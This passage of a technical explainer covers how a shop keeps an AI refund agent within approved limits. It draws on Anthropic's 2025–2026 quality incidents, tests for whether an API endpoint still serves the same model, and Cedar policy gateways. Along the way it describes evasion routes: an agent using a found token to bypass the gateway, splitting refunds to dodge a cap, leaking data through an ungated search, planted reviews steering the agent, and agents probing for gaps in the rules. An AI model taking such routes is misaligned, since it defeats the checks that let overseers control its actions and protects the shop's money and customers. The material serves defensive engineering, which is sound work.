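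A controller usually manages only what the files mention. If an administrator adds the "billing corrections" grant by hand, the controller may find the declared $100 grant intact and leave the new one alone. The controller can catch the addition only if the file is a complete list and anything extra counts as a difference. Like an asset inventory, the controller also misses a test endpoint in a developer's private cloud account.

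The files themselves can also drift. If B is the approved baseline, D the declared configuration and A the actual one, the approval needs

A = D and D = B

and the controller checks only the first half. A manager who raises the cap in the file will get a $500 cap that the controller then enforces. The shop therefore needs a second check, which blocks any edit that departs from the baseline until the reviewers have agreed to it.

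Even with both checks, the file contains only the name of the supplier's model. The shop does not control what the supplier runs under that name.

### Watching how the system behaves

A *service-level objective* is a target for some measured behaviour over a period. The shop might require that 99 per cent of each month's conversations end without staff having to correct the agent. The *error budget* is the number of conversations that may need correction, which is 200 in a month with 20,000 conversations. The team can release changes freely until the budget runs out, then stops adding features and works on reliability.

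In a *canary release*, engineers send a small share of traffic to a new version and compare it with the old one before expanding the release. Cloudflare distributed an oversized bot file without this step in November 2025. Engineers often add a *soak period*, a minimum time that the new version must run before more users get it.

Site reliability methods suit failures that software can count, such as crashes and slow responses. A language model's wrong answer takes no longer to produce than a right one and looks much the same. AI companies therefore rely on automatically scored evaluations and user complaints.

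### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Requests reached servers set up for a different purpose |
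| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out |

None of these faults altered the models' *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. At each step, the weights are used to calculate a probability for every possible next *token* (here a word or part of a word, not a credential). Other software decides which server handles the request, runs the calculation on that server's chips and picks a token. A fault at any of these stages can change the answer, so an approval that fixes only the model version does not rule out such changes.

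The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to *load balancing*, the way a service spreads requests over its machines, and the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so users sent to a wrong server once tended to be sent there again. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

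The error rate also varied by cloud provider. At its peak, the error affected 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004 per cent of those made through Google's. Two companies that recorded the same model name in their baselines could therefore have had quite different error rates.

The compiler fault had a longer history. Sorting every possible token by probability is slow, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate operation to find the most probable ones. It was supposed to err only among improbable tokens, but for certain *batch sizes* (the number of requests a chip processes together) it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for what looked like a smaller problem, which also hid this one. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing that they had fixed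 the cause and not knowing that correct behaviour still depended on it.

The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users described, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). A coding agent that writes a faulty line may correct it after an error message. The task still counts as a pass, even though the user waited longer and saw the mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bad answers hard to find.

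The three faults produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), says detailed user reports helped isolate the faults.

Anthropic switched to the exact method of selecting tokens and accepted a small loss of speed. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, built more sensitive evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. His criticism is fair for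 the compiler fault, because a test can feed random numbers to the fast and exact operations and check that both find the same top token, without judging whether an answer is good. The test would have to run at many batch sizes and in the same set-up as the live service, because the fault disappeared so easily.

No unit test of token selection would have caught the routing error, because every component may have worked as designed while handling the wrong requests. Somebody had to compare servers to find the error.

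### How many requests it takes to see a small fault

Suppose, for illustration, that misrouted requests fail 15 per cent of the time and all others 5 per cent. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5 to 5.08 per cent (0.008 × 10 = 0.08 percentage points).

An engineer who wants to detect a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ needs roughly this many requests in each group:

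n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so the test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80 per cent.

| Comparison | Failure rates | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after, 0.8% misrouted | 5% and 5.08% | about 1.2 million |
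| All traffic before and after, 16% misrouted | 5% and 6.6% | about 3,300 |
| Correct servers and wrong servers | 5% and 15% | about 140 |

The formula squares the difference, so diluting a fault greatly increases the number of answers needed to detect it. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer failed. A small team could mark 280 answers in a few days, but not 2.4 million.

Anthropic could have made the third comparison if its logs recorded which server had handled each request. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, about 17,500 requests would include 140 misrouted ones. The engineers would not have known in advance which servers to suspect, but they could have compared each group of servers with the rest. If they ran 1,000 comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level, they would get about 50 false alarms. Dividing the 5 per cent by 1,000 would correct for this and raise the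 number of requests needed to only about 420 per group.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, but under sticky routing they are not. A hundred bad answers to one user are weaker evidence than a hundred spread over many users, so the real numbers would be higher. Running evaluations on the live service also helps only if they reach each group of servers. If the test requests follow the ordinary routing, fewer than one in 100 will land on a wrong server, and those failures will again be lost in the average.

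### Product settings at fault: Claude Code, spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline in quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this one to three changes to the software around the models. The changes affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. They did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API.

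Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default *reasoning effort*, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. In Anthropic's tests this made the model slightly less capable but much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a notice in the product, but users disliked the results, and it restored the old default on 7 April. Until then, most users had kept the new default. A customer that had tested the agent at high effort and never touched the setting was therefore running a configuration it had not tested.

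On 26 March engineers changed the software to make old sessions cheaper to resume. It was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

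The last change was a line Anthropic added to the system prompt to make a wordy new model briefer. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of testing showed no harm, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

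Detecting a drop of that size, for example from a 70 per cent pass rate to 67 per cent, takes about 3,800 tasks per version by the formula above. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out, but a suite of a few hundred tasks would still often miss the drop.

InfoQ (2026) describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, found evidence of a decline without grading any answers. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's report does not confirm all of this analysis, though the symptoms broadly match. The method would suit the shop, whose logs record how many lookups the agent makes before each refund. If that number falls from two to one, somebody should find out why, even if no customer has complained.

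Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same build as the public, and to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. A soak period has to last longer than the fault takes to appear. Engineers who watched a canary release for 30 minutes could not have found a bug that appears only after an hour of idleness.

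Condition 1 was too narrow for the shop. It fixes the model version and the system prompt, but not the reasoning effort, the version of the surrounding software or how much of the conversation the model sees. An agent the shop had built on the Agent SDK could have changed in all three respects without violating condition 1.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full, and both of its reports are unusually detailed, but from a customer's point of view they came late. Anthropic explained the routing error six weeks after it began, and the fault that deleted reasoning four weeks after it began.

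### Testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model

A customer that does not want to wait can test the supplier's endpoint itself by comparing one large set of answers with another. It can't inspect the weights, and comparing two single answers proves little because the software picks each token partly at random.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the endpoint, and counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character or token. Call this count k. With y and y′ for answers from the trusted copy and z and z′ for answers from the endpoint, the distance between the two sources is

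average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, and the distance is close to zero. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time to find out how large a distance chance alone could produce.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent to detect altered models, such as ones whose weights had been rounded to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven served something different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded the company, and says that no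 provider saw the results before publication.

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so a customer has no trusted copy to compare the endpoint against. The customer can instead save a set of the endpoint's answers from the week of the approval and compare later answers with them. This reveals later changes, but it misses any fault that was already present that week, because the saved answers reflect it too.

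#### Cheaper tests for continuous use

Some suppliers return the log probabilities of tokens along with the text, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and compares the average log probabilities from two periods. In trials on small models, the test could detect a single step of further training. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

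The researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with published weights, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected cases, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so none confirmed a change. The method also needs suppliers to return log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to many suppliers, did so.

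Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, manage with the text alone. They use the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose two tokens lead all the others, and the first one's score exceeds the second's by g. At temperature T, the model picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If the two tokens are exactly tied, g is 0 and each comes up half the time. If a tiny change to the model then raises g to 0.01, the first token's share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which is almost impossible to see. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 per cent, and a handful of requests will reveal the change. If one token was already far ahead, the same change makes no visible difference at low temperature.

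The tester therefore has to find prompts that produce near-ties. To do this, the tester sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial endpoints. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and estimated that it cost a thirtieth as much as comparable tests.

#### When only some requests change

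Both of Chauvin's methods look for a change that affects the whole endpoint, but the routing error affected a small fraction of requests. Several tests from 2026 address a similar problem, in which a reseller secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge and includes such partial routing in trials with 16 commercial endpoints. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguishes full substitution from a mixture of models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of diverted requests. It leaves out changes in reasoning effort, because they don't increase profit for a reseller that charges by the token, so it does not test for changes like Anthropic's of 4 March.

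*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, has the most detailed results. Honest suppliers use different temperatures and default prompts, which shift all of an endpoint's answers a little. The test adjusts for this shared shift, then counts the answers that the advertised model would still be very unlikely to give. When a substitute answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, the test detected the main substitutes between 33 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected them.

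The test also missed a 10 per cent substitution every time, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the advertised model's previous release, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. Both this test and one of the older ones require the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use either on Claude, whose weights are not public. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the older test typically compares each answer with 100 from a local copy of the model.

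None of this would have helped much against the routing error in its first three weeks. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, a batch of 200 independent requests contains fewer than two misrouted ones on average, and about a fifth of the time it contains none. The misrouted requests also went to servers meant for a Claude model, so their answers would probably have been harder to distinguish from correctly routed ones than a rival model's answers would be. With sticky routing, a customer's test account might have reached the right servers every time.

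An alarm from any of these tests shows that something has changed, but not whether the agent has become worse. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy difference on coding tasks. The shop can best use an alarm as a reason to repeat the safety tests. This takes more work than the first round did, because the testers would need about 4,700 attempts on each version to tell whether the success rate of fraudulent requests had doubled from two in 400 to four in 400. Another 400 attempts would be enough only if the agent had become far worse.

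### Harms that a stable average hides

Every failure counts the same against an error budget. If the budget allows 200 failed conversations a month, it is met whether all 200 are clumsy answers about delivery times or one of them gives a stranger another customer's address. A separate objective for leaks does not solve the problem, because leaks are too rare to measure this way. If the leak rate doubles from one to two in 100,000 conversations, the shop needs about 2.4 million conversations in each period to detect the increase, or ten years per period at 20,000 a month. The shop has to prevent leaks by limiting what the agent can read, and stop the agent after a single leak, even if some of the month's budget remains.

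Quality can also rise while safety falls. A new model version that more readily gives refunds to persistent customers may earn better ratings. If the shop judged a canary release on customer satisfaction, it would then favour the more dangerous version. To detect the problem, it would have to include simulated fraud in the comparison.

Many departures from the envelope don't affect the model's behaviour until somebody exploits them. The day after an administrator adds "billing corrections" to the support role, the agent's answers and refunds are the same as before, and a test of the supplier's endpoint shows the same model. The shop has to analyse the permissions directly to notice the new grant.

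## Writing permissions as checkable policy: Cedar and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Software can analyse permissions only if they are in a form it can read. With *policy-as-code*, engineers write access or configuration rules in a language that software can enforce, test and analyse, and keep them in files alongside the rest of the code. To guard against mistakes by its staff, the shop could have a program compare any rule change an administrator proposes with the existing rules, and hold the change back if it would allow more than before. Another program could guard against mistakes by the agent by applying the same rules to every tool call while the agent is working.

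The second check is per-request authorization. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) sets out what this check must guarantee. The same call under the same rules must always get the same decision, so no language model can help decide. If the rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired, the check must refuse the call. The tool must be unable to run without approval, and every decision must leave a signed log entry. An instruction in the system prompt guarantees none of this, as PocketOS found.

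### A gateway that blocks by default

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a group of AWS services for running agents. AWS added a policy feature in December 2025. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a design that treats the model as an untrusted part of the system and checks its tool calls before any tool runs. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and with a policy engine attached, it blocks every call that no rule permits.

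Customers can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for access decisions. A Cedar request has four parts. The *principal* is whoever makes the request, and the *action* is the tool. The *resource* is what the request applies to, which in AgentCore is the gateway. The *context* holds the details, in this case the inputs the model chose for the tool.

A rule for the shop's refunds could look like this:

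```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-support"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.customerId == principal.getTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.amountCents <= 10000
};
```

The amount is in cents, so 10000 means $100. The customer number in the tag comes from a token that the shop's login system issued when the customer signed in, and the model can't alter it. The customer number in `context.input` comes from the model.

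Suppose customer 1182 reports the broken kettle and the agent requests a $60 refund. The gateway checks the token and finds the number 1182, which matches the number the model supplied. The amount, 6000 cents, is less than 10000, so the rule permits the call and the gateway passes it to the payment system. Then the customer talks the agent into requesting a $900 refund. The customer numbers still match, but 90000 is too large. This rule doesn't apply and no other rule permits the call, so the gateway refuses it. The gateway would also refuse the $60 refund if the model had supplied another customer's number.

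The rule doesn't guarantee that the order belongs to the customer. AgentCore's Cedar rules can use the token and the tool's inputs but not the shop's order records, so the model could combine the right customer number with someone else's order number. The payment system can check who owns the order. AgentCore also has rules that depend on earlier calls, and one of these could require that a lookup in the same session returned that order.

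*A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* demonstrates a personal agent, OpenClaw, that makes a new plan when an action is refused. The refusal comes with a reason and sometimes a hint about what would be allowed. In the $900 case, the agent could usefully hand the request to a member of staff, but it could also try to get around the limit with nine refunds of $100.

Blocking by default also protects condition 2, which limits the agent to two tools. When the product team connects the tool that changes delivery addresses, the gateway blocks it until somebody writes a rule for it, which gives the reviewers a chance to object. This protection depends on every rule naming its tools, because a rule that leaves the action open also permits any tools the team connects later.

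### Why "forbid" overrides "permit"

Cedar has two kinds of rule. If P₁ to Pₙ are the sets of requests that the permit rules match, and F₁ to Fₘ are those that the forbid rules match, the gateway allows

(P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) − (F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₘ)

This has the same form as the effective permissions of an AWS role. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because a union is the same in any order. Many firewalls instead apply the first rule that matches, so an engineer who inserts a rule in the wrong place can cancel one further down without editing it.

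Because forbid rules override permit rules, a rule that forbids `issue_refund` above 10000 would keep the cap in force despite a "billing corrections" permit, just as an explicit denial does for a role. To lift the limit, an administrator has to edit or delete the forbid rule, and a reviewer is more likely to notice that change than one more permit among dozens.

A forbid rule that stops with an error blocks nothing, because under the definition in *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), a rule matches a request only if its conditions come out true. The same behavior is safe for a permit rule, since a rule that doesn't match grants no access. Cedar reduces the danger by checking rules in advance against a *schema*, a description of the tools and the types of their inputs. This catches, for instance, a rule that compares a number with text, but a calculation can still overflow when the rule runs.

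The best-known alternative is Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine whose rules are written in a language called Rego. It is more general than Cedar because Rego can query any structured data and return any structured answer. Engineers use it to check server configurations before deployment as well as to decide individual requests. The shop could use it for a rule such as "no machine that runs an agent has a public address", which has no natural principal or action. But the rule writer must decide things that Cedar fixes in advance, including what happens when no rule applies and which rule takes precedence in a conflict. Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, which limits what it can express but lets a program analyze every possible request at once. Cedar's developers also found it far faster than Rego and at least as readable, though they concede that the readability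 judgement is subjective.

### Finding out whether a change grants anything new

A change to the rules grants nothing new if the new rules allow no request that the old ones refuse. Trying every request is impossible, so the analysis turns both sets of rules into logical formulas and passes them to a *solver*, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

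Take the manager who raises the refund cap from $100 to $500 for Christmas. Write t for the customer number in the token, c for the one the model supplies and a for the amount in cents. The old rule allows a refund if

c = t and a ≤ 10,000

and the new rule allows it if

c = t and a ≤ 50,000

The solver looks for a request that satisfies the second line but not the first:

c = t and a ≤ 50,000 and not (c = t and a ≤ 10,000)

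Since c = t has to hold, the part in brackets can fail only if a is above 10,000. That leaves

c = t and 10,000 < a ≤ 50,000

This has many solutions, and the solver needs only one. It might return customer 1182 refunding an order under the same number for 10,001 cents. This *counterexample*, a refund of $100.01, proves that the change grants something new. If the manager lowers the cap again in January, the solver searches for an amount that is at most 10,000 cents and above 50,000 cents. It finds none, so the change can go through without a review.

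Ordinary tests could easily have missed the difference. If the shop had tested only refunds of $60, $100 and $900, the old and new rules would have produced the same result for all three.

The analysis is even more useful when the effect of an edit is hard to see. In an example from AWS, a rule gives discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition so that the exception applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This loosens the rule by narrowing the exception, although adding a condition looks like tightening it. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

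The solver can block the change and show reviewers the $100.01 refund, but they have to decide whether the new permission is acceptable. They also have to choose the right O to compare each proposal with. If O is just the previous version, a manager can raise the limit by $20 every month and each comparison will show only a $20 difference. O should be the approved baseline for every proposal.

### The tools and what AWS has proved about them

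AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes open-source tools that carry out this comparison. For each kind of user and action, they classify the new rules as equivalent to the old, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each version allows something the other denies. AWS offers the command-line program as an example for others to build on, not as a finished product.

AgentCore runs related analyses when an administrator attaches rules to a gateway. These check for logical errors, such as a permit that can never apply because it requires a customer to be in the "gold" and "platinum" tiers at once, or one that allows every call to a tool. A refund cap of $500 contains no such error, so it would pass. To catch the manager's change, the shop has to run the comparison itself as a step in its release process.

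For the ordinary roles that govern access to AWS, the kind that was too broad in the Kiro incident, the equivalent is AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, which compares an updated policy with the existing one. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows developers how to build such checks into their workflow, so that a more permissive policy can fail the check before anyone deploys it. However, the operation compares only two documents. If an administrator leaves the existing policy unchanged and attaches "billing corrections" to the role as a second policy, comparing the two versions of the existing policy will show no difference. To catch the change, the shop would have to compare all the role's policies combined, before and after.

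Torlak reports machine-checked proofs, written in the proof language Lean, for five analyses of Cedar rules. One of these analyses tests whether one set of rules allows everything that another allows, which is how reviewers can check that a change permits nothing new. The proofs show that the analysis is *sound*, so when it reports that no counterexample exists, none does, and reviewers can trust an answer of "nothing new". It is also *complete*, so any counterexample it reports is a request that the rules really would treat differently, not a false alarm.

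The proofs don't cover the solver, which Torlak assumes is correct, or the version AWS runs in production, which developers rewrote in Rust, a faster language. AWS compares the Rust version with the proved version every day on random inputs, which is strong testing but not a proof. On eight example applications, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to prepare and under 40 to solve, so a shop could run the analysis on every edit without a noticeable delay. The tool found redundant or overlapping rules in three of the applications.

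The check for ordinary AWS roles has weaker guarantees. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, the tool AWS developed to analyse access policies. According to Torlak, customers' questions now invoke it a billion times a day, and its translation of policies into formulas is sound but not complete. An engineer can therefore rely on it when it reports no new access, but some of its warnings may be false.

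### Calls that the gateway never handles

These proofs show which requests the gateway's rules allow, but AWS promises to enforce those rules only on traffic that goes through the gateway. If the agent's machine also holds a password for the payment system, the agent can issue a $900 refund directly, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token it had found in a file.

New features can open such a route. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* for November 2026 announce a web search function that a program can call without setting up a gateway. If the agent's role permits this function, the agent can send a customer's address out of the shop in a search query, even though no gateway rule permits a search tool.

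The shop should fix this outside the policy language by keeping the payment credentials only in the gateway, having the payment system reject calls from anywhere else, and limiting the agent's AWS role to calling the gateway. The program that tests the network every hour can then also try to reach each tool directly.

The gateway's settings need monitoring too. AgentCore can run rules in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, which is a sensible way to try out a new rule. If an engineer switches the refund rules to that mode to investigate a complaint and forgets to switch them back, the rules are no longer enforced, but their text still matches the baseline. The baseline therefore has to include the mode as well as the rules' text.

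The software around the rules can also have faults. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that AWS fixed AgentCore's software kit in 2026 after a researcher found flaws that could expose an agent's credentials.

### False identities and tools that change

The refund rule relies on the customer number in the token. The token's signature shows that the login system issued it, but not that the login system identified the customer correctly. A fraudster who has taken over an account gets a genuine token for it. The shop's software could also mix up two conversations and send one customer's token with another customer's request. In both cases the gateway applies the rule correctly, but the request comes from someone other than the customer identified in the token. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft, and the payment system can require a fresh login before refunding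 money to a new card.

The rule also depends on the tool still doing what it did when the reviewers approved it. Cedar receives the tool's name and inputs, but not its code. Suppose the payments team rewrites `issue_refund` to read amounts in whole dollars, but forgets to rename the input. The number is still an integer, so the schema doesn't change, and a comparison of the old and new rules will correctly show that they are equivalent. But a request for 10000 now means $10,000, and the gateway allows it.

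To catch this, the shop has to treat the tool as part of the baseline. It can record a checksum of the tool's code, which changes whenever the code does, and have the gateway's owner renew the rule after each new version. If another company runs the tool, the shop can't see the code, but it can send the tool a known request every day, such as a one-cent refund on a test order, and check that exactly one cent arrives.

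The same release notes include an example from AWS itself. AgentCore's managed harness now gives agents on default settings "the current recommended model" and built-in tools for retrieving web pages, using files and delegating work to other agents. AWS warns that these defaults can change and advises customers who need fixed capabilities to specify the model and tools explicitly. A customer that accepted the defaults at approval has therefore agreed in advance to changes in conditions 1 and 2.

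### Fifty refunds of $100

Cedar's decisions don't depend on earlier ones, which makes Cedar easy to analyse but means that a rule can't keep a running total of refunds. If a customer persuades the agent to issue a $100 refund fifty times, each call passes the rule and the customer gets $5,000.

AWS addresses this with Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent has already done. The gateway keeps a history of each session and checks it at every call. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that forbids further transfers once the total in the last five minutes reaches 3,000. If an agent requests three transfers of 1,000 within five minutes, the gateway approves the first two and refuses the third, because the current request counts towards the total. The shop could forbid any refund that would take the day's total above $100.

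InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an easy mistake to make in such a rule. Agents can send several calls at once. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive together and the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is zero each time and the rule allows all three, despite a cap of $5,000. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, makes it refuse the third.

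The bigger weakness is that the history covers only one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts a new history. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is therefore not a security control against a determined caller. If each conversation counted as a new session, fifty conversations with one refund each would not trigger the shop's daily limit. The shop's own software, not the model, should choose the identifier, and it could use the same one for all of a customer's conversations that day. Even then, adding or editing one of these rules ends all open sessions, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, and the next session starts with an empty history, so correcting a rule at noon would give every customer a second daily allowance.

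A limit on money is safer if the payment system keeps the running total, because that system records every refund, however it was requested. Alternatively, the software around the agent can do the counting and pass the result to a plain Cedar rule. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes a toolkit that does this by including the number of calls so far in the context of each request.

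The shop could also use a rule about sequences to apply Meta's Rule of Two, by forbidding refunds in any session in which the agent has searched the product reviews. This works only if the search is a tool call that passes through the gateway. If the shop's software fetches the reviews itself and pastes them into the prompt, they won't appear in the history.

These rules can slow decisions as the history grows. Cedar's analysis tools also don't work on conditions that depend on history, so the shop can no longer use them to compare the complete old and new rule sets. It can recover most of that comparison by keeping the two kinds of rule separate. If the permit rules are plain Cedar and only forbid rules depend on history, the history rules can only remove permissions, so a proof that the plain rules never allow a refund above $100 still holds for the complete set. The shop can't prove the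 daily limit this way, so it has to test it, including with several simultaneous requests.

### Rules drafted from plain English

Most people who know what an agent should be allowed to do don't write Cedar, so AgentCore lets them describe a rule in English and a language model drafts it in Cedar. Software then checks that the draft refers to real tools and inputs, and the solver looks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or contain impossible conditions. If the solver finds one, the model drafts the rule again. AWS says this loop makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figure.

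A rule can pass these checks and still differ from what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small example. The English requirement is that refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the rule below it tests whether the amount is *less than* 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. No solver would flag this, because each version is internally consistent and only the English shows which one the author wanted.

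This slip errs on the safe side, but a model could just as easily drop the condition that the order must be the customer's own. The shop can have the author answer a few concrete questions before seeing the draft, such as whether the agent may refund exactly $100 or refund a gift to its recipient, and then run the same cases against the rule. Two people could also describe the requirement independently. If the two resulting drafts aren't equivalent, the solver will find a request that they treat differently, and somebody has to decide which answer is right.

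*ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which a model keeps proposing changes to the rules after the first draft. It learns from the tools' specifications, from harmless tasks that the rules wrongly blocked and from attacks that they let through. Each proposal has to pass verification before it takes effect. For the shop, proposals based on wrongly blocked tasks would need the closest review, because a model that keeps loosening rules to unblock tasks would reproduce Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary in software.

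### Research systems

Many other systems check an agent's tool calls against a policy, but researchers disagree about whether a model should help make the decision. A model can apply a rule such as "refund if the customer has a good reason", which no Cedar condition can capture. *PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks tools that change data until a model judges, from facts that other tools have confirmed, that the agent has met every requirement in the written policy.

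*NOMOS* (2026) measures the extra model calls and time that such judgement requires. In PolicyGuard, an earlier system, a model reads the whole conversation before every call that changes something. In 250 simulated conversations with an airline's customer-service agent, a rebuilt version of PolicyGuard needed 347 additional model calls and lengthened the average simulation by 74 per cent. The fixed checks that *NOMOS* generates from the same kind of written policy need no model calls and take microseconds. These figures don't show which approach stops more violations. The model-based check also gets worse when somebody swaps the model behind it, so a shop that relied on one would have a second model to keep within approved conditions.

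*AgentCap* (2026) adds a check on where a tool's inputs came from. The shop's engineers would mark the customer's request and certain database fields as trusted, and retrieved text as untrusted. The system can then permit a payment that the user asked for and refuse one whose recipient came from a document the agent had read. This would block a payment to an attacker's account number supplied by a planted review. It would probably not block refunds prompted by the review that tells the agent everyone with this kettle is owed one, because the order number, customer and amount would all come from trusted fields, and the review would supply only the reason for the refund.

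Some newer systems also come with proofs. In *Agenra* (2026), which handles limits that depend on earlier calls, the core that makes the decisions is written in Lean and has proofs attached. The paper lists the parts that must still be trusted, including the Python code that translates the policies and the connection to the tools. As a precaution, the system counts an approved call against the agent's quota even if the tool then fails. The paper also notes that a monitor can't enforce a requirement missing from the policy. If the shop's reviewers never considered gift orders, a proof about the rules won't reveal the omission.

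Refused calls are useful evidence. *AgentCap* records each one and lowers the agent's trust score, and an agent whose score falls below a threshold gets no further permissions. An agent searching for a gap in the rules can therefore be detected before it finds one. The shop could start by counting refusals. If the gateway usually refuses five refunds a day and one morning refuses fifty, either a customer has found a new way to persuade the agent or somebody has changed the agent, and the reviewers will want to know that day.

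## Approval that depends on continuous evidence: government authorization to operate

A jump in refused calls is useful only if somebody has the authority to decide whether the agent keeps running. For each computer system, US federal agencies give that authority to a named senior government leader, the *authorizing official*. By signing an *authorization to operate* (ATO), the official accepts, on the agency's behalf, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

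### What the official signs

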